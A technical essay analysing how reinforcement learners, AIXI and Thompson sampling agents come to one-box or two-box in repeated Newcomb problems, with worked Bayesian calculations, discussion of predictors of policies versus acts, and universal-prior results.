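The main theorem applies only to policies that converge. For policies that don't, Bell and colleagues studied how often a learner takes each action in the long run. They looked at problems with a single state and learners that come to choose the action with the highest estimate almost every time. If such a learner's long-run frequencies converge, every action it takes in a positive share of rounds must pay the same amount when the learner always takes that action. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and always two-boxing pays $1,000, so a learner whose frequencies converge takes one of the two options in nearly all of its rounds.

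Their conditions allow the learner to settle on one-boxing as well as two-boxing. The learner can keep exploring an action while the action's frequency falls to zero, even if those trials look better than its usual action. This can happen only if the action does worse than the usual one once the learner adopts it. Two-boxing meets this condition because it pays $1,001,000 when the learner rarely does it but $1,000 when it becomes a habit.

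The arithmetic for an ε-greedy learner with plain averages shows how this could work. Let exploration be so rare that the box is in effect always full while the learner prefers one box and always empty while it prefers both. Q(one) is then $1,000,000. Each exploratory try of both boxes pays $1,001,000. Once these tries lift Q(both) above $1,000,000, the learner switches to two-boxing, and the predictor responds by leaving the box empty. The next reward is $1,000, which pulls Q(both) down again. After m exploratory tries and k such lapses, Q(both) is higher than Q(one) only if:

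1,001,000m + 1,000k > 1,000,000(m + k), or m > 999k

After the first lapse, the learner therefore needs 999 more exploratory tries before each new lapse, which lasts one round. With a constant step size of 0.1 instead of plain averages, it needs about 44 tries. The learner keeps switching back to two boxes, so its policy never converges, but it takes one box in almost every round. This does not contradict the theorem, because Q(both) mixes rewards from two different policies and never stays accurate for either for long.

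The same learner can also get stuck taking both boxes. If it starts out two-boxing, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the learner earns nothing when it occasionally tries one box. Q(one) stays at zero, Q(both) stays near $1,000, and the policy converges to two-boxing, as the theorem permits. Finding a single full box in its first few hundred tries of one-boxing would be enough to make it switch. So action averages favour two boxes under any fixed policy, but which choice a learner settles on can depend on how quickly its policy changes and what it finds early on.

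### Who can see the random bits

These results seem to contradict Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning-theoretic AI alignment. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she wrote that in the repeated Newcomb problem "any reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm will converge to one-boxing", because one-boxing brings in the money. Taken literally, this is too strong. A learner that adjusts its policy slowly and keeps accurate averages will take both boxes against a predictor that predicts its policy, and the theorem rules out convergence to one-boxing for any value-based learner that meets its assumptions.

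But Kosoy had a different predictor in mind. Later in the same discussion she points out that a predictor can be perfect only if the agent does not randomise or the predictor has access to the outcomes of the random draws that decide the agent's actions. In either case it predicts the act itself, and action averages lead to one-boxing against it.

Whether the predictor can foresee the learner's random draws can by itself determine which choice earns more. If a learner one-boxes with probability 0.9 and the predictor knows only this number, taking one box averages $900,000 and taking both averages $901,000. If the predictor also has the seed of the learner's random number generator, it can work out each draw in advance, and the averages become $1,000,000 and $1,000, even though the learner's program and policy are the same. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,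 a reader makes the same point about twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The reader argues that ordinary training leads to causal-looking behaviour because the random draws are uncorrelated with anything in the environment, and that twins who shared the same draws would not behave as CDT recommends.

The predictor does not need to see many of the draws. Suppose that it foresees the learner's act in a share s of the rounds, chosen independently of the act, and goes by the policy in the rest. The averages are then:

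One box: 1,000,000(s + (1 − s)x)

Both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − s)x + 1,000

In the usual million-dollar version, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when 1,000,000s is more than 1,000, where s is the share of acts the predictor foresees. The predictor therefore needs to foresee only slightly more than one act in a thousand, and the learner comes to two-box only if its randomness is almost completely hidden from the predictor. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, where the visible sum is half the hidden one, the predictor would have to foresee more than half of the acts.

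In software, an agent's random draws are not always hidden from the predictor. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* requires identically trained copies of an agent to act identically within the same run of a program, and suggests letting them all read from one pool of random numbers generated in advance. An environment that ran such a copy to decide how to fill the boxes would predict every draw correctly.

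Kosoy treats a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities as a more difficult variant, because the agent can hardly learn from experience that the predictor does this. While the agent's policy stays the same, its choices and the contents of the box are uncorrelated. The pattern appears only when the agent compares stretches of rounds played under different policies. She also says that an agent will converge to two-boxing if the predictor analyses its source code and ignores its choices. Bell and colleagues proved a similar result two years later.

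## How can AIXI come to treat its choice as the cause of the money?

AIXI does not randomise. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so anyone who knew its policy and its history would also know its next action. The difference between predicting the policy and predicting the action, which mattered so much for learners that randomise, therefore disappears. Whether AIXI takes one box or two depends on the kind of world model it can form.

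### AIXI's formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the agent in one line. Suppose that AIXI will live for m rounds and is about to act in round k. Write a for an action, r for a reward and e for a percept, which includes the reward. AIXI then takes the action:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

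The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what varies. The formula is easiest to read from the right. There, q is a computer program, and U is a universal machine, which can run any program. U takes the program and the sequence of actions as input and outputs a sequence of percepts. Each program is therefore a complete hypothesis about how the world would respond to anything AIXI might do.

The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the program's weight, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program 1/1,048,576. Every extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI starts out favouring simple worlds.

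AIXI learns through the condition after q in the last sum, which counts a program only if it prints exactly these percepts when it receives these actions. The first k − 1 rounds have already happened, so the condition permanently excludes any program that would have printed something else in one of them. AIXI never adjusts the programs that remain.

AIXI plans by alternating maxima and sums. It doesn't know its future percepts, so it averages over them using the weights of the surviving programs. It also assumes that it will pick the best action in each later round, given what it has seen by then. With two actions and two possible contents of the opaque box, each round has four possible continuations, and ten rounds have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

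That tree is large but finite. The sum over programs makes AIXI incomputable. It has infinitely many terms, and no general method can tell which programs will run forever without printing their next percept. A computer can only approach the sum by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "limit-computable", and says that a direct approximation is feasible for very small repeated games, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with two moves per player.

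### What a program may read before it prints

AIXI's hypotheses must be what Hutter (2003) calls chronological, meaning that in each round they produce a percept only after reading the agent's action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the agent and its environment as two machines that share two tapes. In each round, the agent writes its action on one tape, the environment reads the action and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads the percept before the next round begins.

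A chronological program prints the percept for round 10 after reading only the actions for rounds 1 to 10. The percept may depend on those actions and on earlier percepts, but not on what AIXI will do in round 11. If a hypothesis assigns probabilities to percepts, the probability of the percepts up to round 10 must be the same whatever action comes in round 11.

The condition concerns the order in which AIXI receives information, which can differ from the order of events in the world. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the predictor fills the opaque box before AIXI acts, but AIXI sees the contents only afterwards, so the action comes before the contents in AIXI's history. A program that reads the action and then computes what was in the box is therefore a legitimate hypothesis, even though it reverses the physical order. In the bare version of the game, AIXI receives no percept between the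 filling and the choice that could conflict with this hypothesis.

The same format also rules out hypotheses in which the outcome depends on AIXI's policy or on AIXI's opinion of what it is likely to do, because a program receives AIXI's actions but neither of these. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a game that depends on such opinions. An agent must pick one of n boxes. A predictor works out how probable the agent considers each choice, and puts the prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. An agent that is unsure of its own choice must then assign probability at least 1 − 1/n to picking a box without the prize.

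Hoang points out that this cannot happen in AIXI's framework, because the expected reward for an act has to be the same however probable the act was. The drawback is that AIXI's hypotheses can only refer to the act, so it cannot consider the usual description of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills the box because of the kind of agent it faces.

### The shortest program that fits

Consider two short programs for the game. Both read AIXI's action, settle what was in the opaque box, work out the reward and print the result. They differ in how they settle the contents:

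- The coin program makes the box full or empty with equal probability, whatever the action.
- The action program makes the box full if AIXI took one box and empty if it took both, and then switches the result with probability 1%.

When the predictor forecasts the act correctly 99% of the time, no program can be more accurate than the action program. A detailed physical account that includes the scan of AIXI, the forecast and somebody filling the box would give the same percepts the same probabilities. AIXI weighs programs only by their length and output, so it gives the physical account no extra weight for being true. The physical account is almost certainly longer, and AIXI would then give it less weight.

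A program that followed the physical order would also have to fill the box before reading the action. To do that reliably for every possible history, it would need to compute AIXI's choice by itself, and no program can do so because AIXI is incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state the general point: AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. None of its hypotheses contains an exact simulation of AIXI. (A predictor of AIXI faces the same obstacle, so it must either be more powerful than any computer or use an approximation that happens to be right 99% of the time.)

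Agents with finite resources face the same obstacle. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, is meant to do at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per round. AIXItl itself needs on the order of t · 2^l steps per round, so a program with only t steps could not simulate it either. Aryal and colleagues argue that real agents are in a similar position, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no manageable set of hypotheses can be expected to include a complete description of the world.

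AIXI only needs to model the relation between its actions and its percepts, not a world that includes itself. This relation can be simple even when the process behind it isn't. A program for the rule "the contents match the action 99 times in 100" takes very few bits. It doesn't have to compute AIXI's choice, the hardest part of the calculation, because it receives that choice as input. In this narrower sense the problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

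Hutter proved that the predictions of AIXI's mixture approach the true probabilities of the percepts whenever those probabilities are computable. The result covers only percepts that follow actions AIXI takes. AIXI therefore comes to expect a full box after taking one box and an empty box after taking two, as long as it keeps making each choice.

### How many rounds it takes

The action program needs extra instructions to connect the contents with the action. If these make it 20 bits longer than the coin program, its initial weight is lower by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

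Both programs use chance, but the programs in AIXI's formula are deterministic. Hutter explains that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so each program can be treated as many copies, each with a different list of random results written into it. In every round, half of the coin program's remaining copies print the wrong contents and drop out. The action program loses 1% of its remaining copies when the predictor is right and 99% when it is wrong.

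The total weight of the coin program's copies is therefore multiplied by 0.5 in every round, and that of the action program's copies by 0.99 or 0.01. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for such agents, notes that under this rule experience refutes a hypothesis outright only if the hypothesis gave it probability zero. Neither program ever gives the agent's experience probability zero, so each only gains or loses weight relative to the other.

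A correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the action program by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which is worth log₂(1.98), or about 0.986 bits. A wrong one multiplies them by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, a loss of about 5.644 bits. The average gain per round is:

0.99 × 0.986 − 0.01 × 5.644 ≈ 0.92 bits

The action program starts 20 bits behind, so it becomes the more probable of the two after 20/0.92, or about 22 rounds.

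AIXI's choice changes earlier. Let w be the probability of the action program, and suppose for simplicity that only these two programs matter. If the coin program is right, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both $501,000. If the action program is right, they are worth $990,000 and $11,000. The expected payoffs are:

One box: 500,000(1 − w) + 990,000w = 500,000 + 490,000w

Both boxes: 501,000(1 − w) + 11,000w = 501,000 − 490,000w

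One-boxing is better when 980,000w is greater than 1,000, or w exceeds 1/980, which is about 0.1%. The table shows how w and the two payoffs change if every round brings the average amount of evidence:

| Rounds played | Probability of the action program | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 5 | 0.002% | $500,011 | $500,989 |
| 10 | 0.056% | $500,273 | $500,727 |
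| 11 | 0.105% | $500,516 | $500,484 |
| 15 | 1.3% | $506,522 | $494,478 |
| 22 | 54% | $763,858 | $237,142 |
| 30 | 99.5% | $987,446 | $13,554 |

After 11 rounds, one-boxing is the better single choice, although AIXI still considers it almost 950 times more likely that the box is filled by chance. This is because taking one box costs only $1,000 if the coin program is right, while taking both costs $979,000 if the action program is right. In Bell and colleagues' version, the visible sum is half the hidden one, so the two mistakes cost about the same. One-boxing is better only when w is above 51%, so the switch also comes at about round 22.

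These figures are averages, and individual runs vary. In 81% of runs, the predictor makes no mistakes in the first 21 rounds, and the action program takes the lead in round 21. One early mistake delays this to round 28. The 20 bits are only an illustration, because program lengths depend on the universal machine's programming language. Each additional bit adds about 1.1 rounds. If the action program were 40 bits longer, one-boxing would become the better single choice after about 33 rounds, and the action program would take the lead after about 44.

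The calculation also assumes that AIXI takes each option about half of the time. If it only ever took one box, the box would be full in 99% of rounds, and a program that fills it with probability 0.99 regardless of the action would fit just as well. Evidence that the action matters comes from rounds with different actions. The more lopsided the mix is, the less evidence each round brings against the best program that ignores the action:

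| Share of rounds with one box | Evidence per round | Rounds needed to make up 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 bits | 22 |
| 90% | 0.41 bits | 48 |
| 99% | 0.06 bits | 336 |

AIXI might not vary its actions at all. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that it can stay with a policy that isn't the best one.

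### A cause in the model

By round 30, nearly all of the weight is on a program that calculates the contents of the box from AIXI's action. Changing the action in this program changes the contents, so in AIXI's model, taking one box causes the money to be there.

In a 2019 comment on Finnveden's post, Kosoy explained her claim that reinforcement learners one-box even though they look like causal decision theorists. She wrote that "in the learned model, the 'causal' relationships are not physical causality". The agent sees the money whenever it takes one box, so it comes to believe that taking one box leads to the money.

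Kosoy's broader complaint is that philosophers first assume a kind of model, such as a network of physical causes, and then treat how an agent should decide with it as a separate problem. She argues that the two problems belong together and that a kind of model has meaning only together with a method for learning such models. An agent that learns from its percepts may be unable to arrive at the model the philosophers assumed.

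AIXI's choice matches the contents of the boxes because the way AIXI works led to both the forecast and the choice. The programs in AIXI's mixture can't represent this common cause, because they take the actions as given and output only percepts. If what AIXI sees depends on what it has just done, a program can represent that dependence only as an effect of the action.

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen and doesn't suppose that the game is simulating him. For such a player, whatever reliably follows a button press is something the button does. (They also study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, to which this doesn't apply in the same way.)

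AIXI's calculation has the form that causal decision theory requires. It uses the same probability for each program whichever act it is considering, so its choice is never evidence about which program is right. At round 22, for example, it gives the action program 54% whether it is evaluating one-boxing or two-boxing. Wyeth and Hutter call its mixture "explicitly causal". AIXI still takes one box because, in the program it has come to believe, the contents of the box depend on the act.

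The dependence can be called a learned causal relation because, in AIXI's model, percepts depend on the agent's actions, whatever physical process produces them. Within the game, AIXI has no reason to doubt this relation. Kosoy mentions a similar hypothesis from another prediction problem. That hypothesis is false about physical causes but consistent with everything the agent observes. Somebody has to interfere with the game to reveal the difference between the learned relation and the physical causes.

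### Overriding the arm

Suppose AIXI acts through a robot arm and has settled on taking one box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the opaque box is nearly always full. One day the predictor fills the box, not foreseeing that a bystander will then seize the arm and make it take both boxes.

The bystander interferes too late to physically affect the box, so the arm collects $991,000 on average, $1,000 more than usual. If taking both boxes emptied the opaque one, the average would be $11,000. The "do" in the formula for causal decision theory stands for this kind of outside intervention, which shows that the arm's movement does not cause the money to be there.

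Whether the test would expose an error in AIXI's model depends on what the model counts as the action. AIXI's history records the signal it sent, "one box". If a program sets the box's contents from that signal, it correctly predicts a full box. Another program might set the contents from the position of the arm, which AIXI can see if it has a camera. The two programs made the same predictions while the arm followed the signal, but the second is wrong when the arm is overridden. Each such override provides about 6.5 bits of evidence against the second program, so four would usually overcome a head start of 20 bits. AIXI would then have a better model, in which its signal fills the box and its arm only collects the contents.

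The signal does not physically cause the money either, since AIXI sends it after the box is filled. The bystander could show this only by interfering earlier and replacing the signal itself. AIXI works out that it should take one box, but the bystander changes the output to "both boxes", which the history records as AIXI's action. The action program then expects an empty box and is wrong 99% of the time.

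AIXI is badly prepared for this second kind of interference because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. It could still learn that the usual rule fails in certain rounds if some percept, such as a view of the bystander at the controls, identified those rounds. Without such a percept, it could only conclude that the predictor had become less reliable.

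### Opening the box early

The other test is to look inside the opaque box after it is filled and before AIXI chooses. A bystander who does so finds either a million dollars or nothing, and the contents stay the same whatever AIXI does next. The bystander concludes that the choice does not cause the money, because the money was there before AIXI chose.

If the bystander keeps quiet, AIXI's data do not contain the discovery. AIXI's percepts are the same as before, so the action program continues to predict them and AIXI continues to take one box.

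If the bystander instead shows AIXI the contents, AIXI receives a percept, "full" or "empty", before it acts. The chronological condition forbids a program to set a percept from a later action, so the action program can't print the contents in time, because it calculates them from an action it hasn't yet read. A program for the new game has to predict the contents from what has already happened, for example from AIXI's choices in earlier rounds.

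Once AIXI has seen what is in the box, its remaining programs should no longer differ about the contents. In all of those where the contents then stay the same, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in that round. AIXI therefore takes both unless later rewards depend on the choice. A predictor that is right 99% of the time usually predicts this and leaves the box empty, so AIXI averages $11,000 a round. It averages $990,000 when the box stays closed until it has chosen.

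## Could knowledge of physics keep AIXI taking both boxes?

So far, AIXI has known only the game. Suppose instead that it has watched the world through a camera for years before playing. AIXI then gives most of its weight to programs that simulate ordinary physics. In such a program, money that somebody puts in a box stays there, and AIXI's later arm movements don't change what is inside.

In a 2014 online discussion, several people argued about what this better-informed AIXI would do. One expected it to take both boxes because it would know that the boxes' contents were already settled. Another replied that AIXI's formula lets the contents depend on the choice without any influence backwards in time. A third said the answer depends on AIXI's history and on its universal machine. Nobody can run AIXI, but its formula is precise enough that we can check these arguments against it.

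### The argument from physics

The participant who expected two-boxing sorted AIXI's remaining programs into three classes:

1. The opaque box already contains the million.
2. The opaque box is already empty.
3. The contents depend on the action that the program receives from AIXI.

AIXI evaluates both actions with the same program. In the first two classes, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, so AIXI takes both if these classes have nearly all the weight. A predictor can work this out without computing AIXI's formula, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

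The participant argued that the third class should have little weight by imagining that AIXI first watches 1,000 other players. AIXI sees the predictor fill each player's boxes in advance and forecast correctly every time, while AIXI's own boxes stay in view, untouched. AIXI learns that the predictor studies players and fills the boxes early. A program in the third class would need an exception for AIXI, in which the predictor drops this method and reads AIXI's action from the program's input. The exception makes the program longer without explaining anything AIXI has seen. The participant concluded that AIXI becomes more like a causal decision theorist as it learns more about the world.

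The comparison used for the coin program also determines how much weight "nearly all" has to be. If the programs in the third class describe a perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better single choice once the class's weight, w, exceeds 1/1,000.

If each side had just one program, the exception would have to add at least about 10 bits to a program's length to keep AIXI taking both boxes, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It could easily add more. Even the main critic of the argument from physics said only that it would add "under a hundred bits".

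### The action as an input

This critic objected that the argument assumes the action enters the simulated world only when AIXI moves, so it would have to act backward in time to affect the box. But in the formula, the action is part of the program's input. AIXI evaluates one-boxing and two-boxing in separate runs, each with a different action in the input, and the two runs need not have the same past. A program can use the input to determine what the simulated predictor foresaw, and then simulate events in their normal order.

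The critic compared this to determinism. If physics is deterministic, a world where someone goes to the shop today and a world where they stay at home must have differed from the start. A predictor could have detected the difference long ago, without today's trip influencing the prediction.

The critic is right that the formula allows such programs. The chronological condition limits only what a program prints before it reads the action. In round 10, a program can therefore read the action, simulate how the box was filled before that action, and then print what was in the box. Such a program fails only if AIXI could see the money going in.

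The comparison with determinism does not show that these programs have much weight. AIXI's mixture also contains programs in which the input moves only the arm and the past is the same for both actions. In such a program, the arm moves without its usual physical cause. This breaks the simulated laws of physics, but AIXI does not penalize it.

Another participant suggested a program that guesses AIXI's action at the start, lets the simulated predictor read the guess, and stops printing if AIXI does something else. They thought this would add only a small constant to the program's length. If two such programs have equal length, and one guesses "one box" while the other guesses "both", together they favour one-boxing. When AIXI evaluates one-boxing, only the first program prints a percept, with a reward of $1,000,000. When it evaluates two-boxing, only the second does, with a reward of $1,000.

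But the penalty for these programs grows with the number of rounds, because they need a guess for each one. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of guesses for n rounds and only one is correct, so the programs' total weight halves in each round. The weight of the coin program, which fills the box at random, also halves in each round, so the guessing programs never gain weight relative to it. The action program receives AIXI's choice as input and loses no weight if the predictor is perfect. The guesses add little to a program's length only when AIXI's choices follow a simple pattern, such as always taking both boxes.

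### History and the universal machine

The participant who took the third position pointed out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. If someone explained the problem to it in English, it would rely on what had followed similar explanations and actions in the past. Its choice might agree with CDT, EDT or neither. The formula supports this view, because the choice depends on whether w is above 1/1,000, and AIXI's history and universal machine determine w.

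Watching other players gives AIXI strong evidence that the predictor can foresee their choices. If those choices follow no simple pattern, a program that stores 1,000 choices and 1,000 forecasts separately is about 1,000 bits longer than one that derives both from the same source. Because AIXI sees the other players' choices as percepts, a program can generate a player's character first and then use it to generate both the box's contents and the choice, but no program generates AIXI's own choice.

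AIXI's expectation about its own box then depends on when it saw the contents of the other players' boxes. If it watched the predictor fill them, a program has to print the contents before the players choose, so it would need a separate rule to make AIXI's box depend on AIXI's action. If AIXI saw the contents only when the players opened their boxes, the rule "the box is full if the player takes one" covers everyone, including AIXI.

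AIXI's own rounds are more direct evidence. The critic of the argument from physics imagined an AIXI that lives in a house and plays many times. It doesn't always want the million, because the cash might attract burglars, so it takes one box on some days and both on others. The contents match its choice every time. The critic's opponent objected that a repeated game is not Newcomb's problem at all. Each round halves the weight of any program that fills the box without being able to foresee the choice. Even if the exception for AIXI takes 100 bits to specify, w reaches 1/1,000 after about 90 such rounds. Knowledge of physics therefore cannot keep AIXI taking both boxes for long if it has other reasons to vary its choices.

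The universal machine determines how long each program is. This matters little for an agent that only predicts, because changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that AIXI has no such guarantee. If the agent runs for a fixed number of rounds, then for every policy there is a universal machine that makes it the only optimal one. So one machine makes AIXI take both boxes in every round, and another makes it take one. A third makes all actions look equally good, so AIXI's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Settling the 2014 dispute therefore requires an assumption about the machine in addition to AIXI's formula.

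### What one trial is worth

Suppose AIXI's knowledge of physics has led it to take both boxes from the start, so a perfect predictor has left the opaque box empty every time. The hypothesis that the box is always empty and the hypothesis that one-boxing would fill it both gave probability 1 to every percept so far, so their relative weights are the same after 10,000 rounds as they were before the first.

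Only taking one box can separate the two hypotheses. Let w now be the weight of the hypothesis that one-boxing fills the box, let the rest be on "always empty", and let m be the number of rounds left. If AIXI never tries one box, it earns 1,000m. If it tries once and finds the million, it will take one box from then on and earn 1,000,000m in total. If it finds nothing, it has lost $1,000 and goes back to taking both. The trial is worthwhile when:

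999,000m · w > 1,000(1 − w), or w > 1/(999m + 1)

| Rounds left | Smallest weight at which a trial pays | Handicap this can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 10 | 1 in 9,991 | 13.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 in 999,001 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 999,000,001 | 29.9 bits |

AIXI does this calculation automatically, because its formula averages over what it might see and accounts for how it would act afterwards. With 1,000 rounds left, it would try one box even if it gave the idea only about a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

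If AIXI discounts future rewards with discount factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) replaces m. At γ = 0.9, this is 10, so a trial is worthwhile only if the weight is at least 1 in 9,991, even if the game goes on forever.

### Why AIXI may never try

The weight w may be too small to make trying one box worthwhile. With a handicap of 20 bits, a trial is worthwhile if at least 1,050 rounds are left. With a handicap of 100 bits, it would take more than 10²⁷ rounds. Taking both boxes never changes w, and the number of rounds left only falls, so if a trial isn't worthwhile in the first round, it won't be in any later round unless AIXI learns something relevant outside the game.

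AIXI also considers hypotheses on which one-boxing does lasting harm. Suppose that it gives weight v to the hypothesis that an agent that ever takes one box gets nothing from then on. The trial is then worthwhile when:

999m · w > m · v + (1 − w − v)

A longer future now raises the stakes on both sides, so as m grows, the smallest sufficient w approaches v/999 instead of falling towards zero. If v is 1%, AIXI needs a w of about 11 in a million when 1,000 rounds are left, and at least about 10 in a million however many are left.

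*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes an extreme case, the dogmatic prior. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, it never sees evidence against this environment.

Suppose the chosen policy is always to take both boxes, and the dogmatic environment has 1,024 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Even if departing from the policy earned the highest possible reward under the ordinary mixture, $1,001,000 in every round, AIXI would value departing at only $1,001,000/1,025, or about $977 a round. That is less than the $1,000 a round it has learned two-boxing pays, so it never takes one box. The universal machine behind this prior need not be very strange by the usual measure, since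 programs for the ordinary machine need only 10 extra bits to run on it.

The paper calls such machines unnatural but reports that an attempt to define a natural one failed. Its result applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners whose priors can weight environments arbitrarily. They can get stuck on any option that gives some reward, even in a simple game where each option has a fixed average reward. The repeated Newcomb problem is such a game when the predictor predicts the agent's act.

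Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in some computable environments, even in the limit. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) explains this by the danger of permanent loss. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its own beliefs as AIXI does, avoids actions it believes are dangerous, so it never finds out whether they are. In the repeated Newcomb problem, one-boxing can cost at most $1,000 in a round, but an agent that has never tried it may not know that.

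However, the Bayes-optimal policy does become optimal if the agent considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which roughly speaking no mistake is permanent, and looks further and further ahead as time passes. This result does not cover AIXI, which considers all computable environments, including those in which mistakes can be permanent.

### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that has the same kind of beliefs but uses them differently. It repeats three steps:

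1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a block of rounds.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

Each block has to be long enough to include nearly all of the discounted future. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the first 44 rounds carry 99% of the total weight.

Suppose that this agent starts out taking both boxes and gives positive weight w to the hypothesis that one-boxing fills the opaque box. At each draw, it picks this hypothesis with probability w and takes one box, without calculating whether the trial is worth the cost. The weight w stays the same until the agent first picks the hypothesis, so the chance that it never does so in n draws is (1 − w)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. The first full box rules out both the hypothesis that the box is always empty and the dogmatic environment,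 which would have paid nothing.

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment in a countable class, such as all computable ones, the expected difference between the best possible value and the agent's own value tends to zero. The agent may still make infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become less and less likely. An agent that has settled on one box might draw the hypothesis that two-boxing will pay $1,001,000 from round 5,000 on, and take both boxes then to test it. There is always another such hypothesis that starts at a later round. Leike and colleagues show that in a similar example, the agent almost surely keeps making tests that lose reward forever.

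They also prove that the agent's regret, the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This result needs the further assumption that an agent can recover most of the value after any mistake by switching to the best policy. The assumption holds for fresh boxes and a predictor of the act, because earlier choices don't affect later rounds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that without it, even the best policy for discounted rewards can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

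Because the agent draws its hypothesis at random, the outcome depends on what the predictor can foresee. A predictor that foresees the act itself also foresees the draw, so it fills the box the first time the agent tries one-boxing. If the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, it expects two-boxing and will probably leave the box empty that first time. But the agent follows the drawn hypothesis for a whole block, so this predictor could infer the agent's next choices from the first and fill the box for the rest of the block.

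Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues give an example with one safe option, which gives a reward slightly below 1, and n others. One of the others gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one is best. If n is 100 and the safe option gives 0.99, always taking the safe option loses 1 point over 100 rounds compared with knowing the best one. The Thompson sampler tries about 50 options before it finds the best, and loses about 50 points. In an environment with real traps, it would eventually walk into them. AIXI's refusal to experiment can therefore be sensible given its beliefs, even when it costs a million dollars a round.

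The guarantees also don't specify how long learning takes. If the hypothesis that one-boxing fills the box has a handicap of 20 bits, the agent needs about a million draws on average before it first picks that hypothesis. With blocks of 44 rounds, that is about 46 million rounds of taking both boxes. If knowledge of physics raised the handicap to 100 bits, the agent would need about 10³⁰ draws.

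## Does repetition turn Newcomb's problem into a different one?

One participant in the 2014 dispute about AIXI objected that a repeated game is not Newcomb's problem. One reason to think so is that today's choice can physically affect tomorrow's prediction. This gives even a causal reasoner a reason to take one box, since giving up $1,000 now can bring in $1 million later. If learners take one box for that reason, we can't infer anything from their choice about someone who faces the problem only once.

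Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, bases a similar view on game theory. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had argued that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner, in which cooperating corresponds to taking one box. Schmidt-Petri concludes from results about repeated dilemmas that one should take one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it is played once. Causal theorists would then be right about the single game and one-boxers about the repeated one. Nozick's description is ambiguous between the two games, which would help explain why both answers seem right to so many people.

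Whether this explains what learners do depends on how the predictor makes its forecast.

### A predictor that goes by the record

Take a predictor from the record that fills the opaque box exactly when the agent took one box k rounds earlier. With k = 1, it copies the agent's previous move, a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat. Taking one box now costs the agent $1,000, because an old choice has already determined what the box holds. But it also adds $1,000,000 to the reward k rounds from now. With a discount factor γ, one-boxing pays when:

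1,000,000γᵏ > 1,000, or γᵏ > 0.001

At γ = 0.9, the million is worth about $1,061 if it comes after 65 rounds and about $955 if it comes after 66, so one-boxing pays for lags of up to 65 rounds. The table compares this with Bell and colleagues' payoffs, where the visible sum is half the hidden one:

| Discount factor | Longest lag with $1,000 and $1,000,000 | Longest lag with 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
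| 0.5 | 9 rounds | None (a tie at 1) |
| 0.9 | 65 rounds | 6 rounds |
| 0.99 | 687 rounds | 68 rounds |
| 0.999 | 6,904 rounds | 692 rounds |

In all of these cases, one-boxing causes a later box to be full, so CDT recommends it and the objection is correct.

A longer memory in the predictor can weaken the motive to take one box. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of all past rounds in which the agent took one box. A choice in round t changes that share by only 1/t in the next round, and by less after that. At γ = 0.9, the discounted gain from one-boxing is about $9,000,000/(t + 9). After about 9,000 rounds, this is less than the $1,000 gained by taking both boxes, so a causal reasoner takes both from then on. Its earlier choices still make the box likely to be full at first, but after another 9,000 rounds the probability has fallen to about one half.

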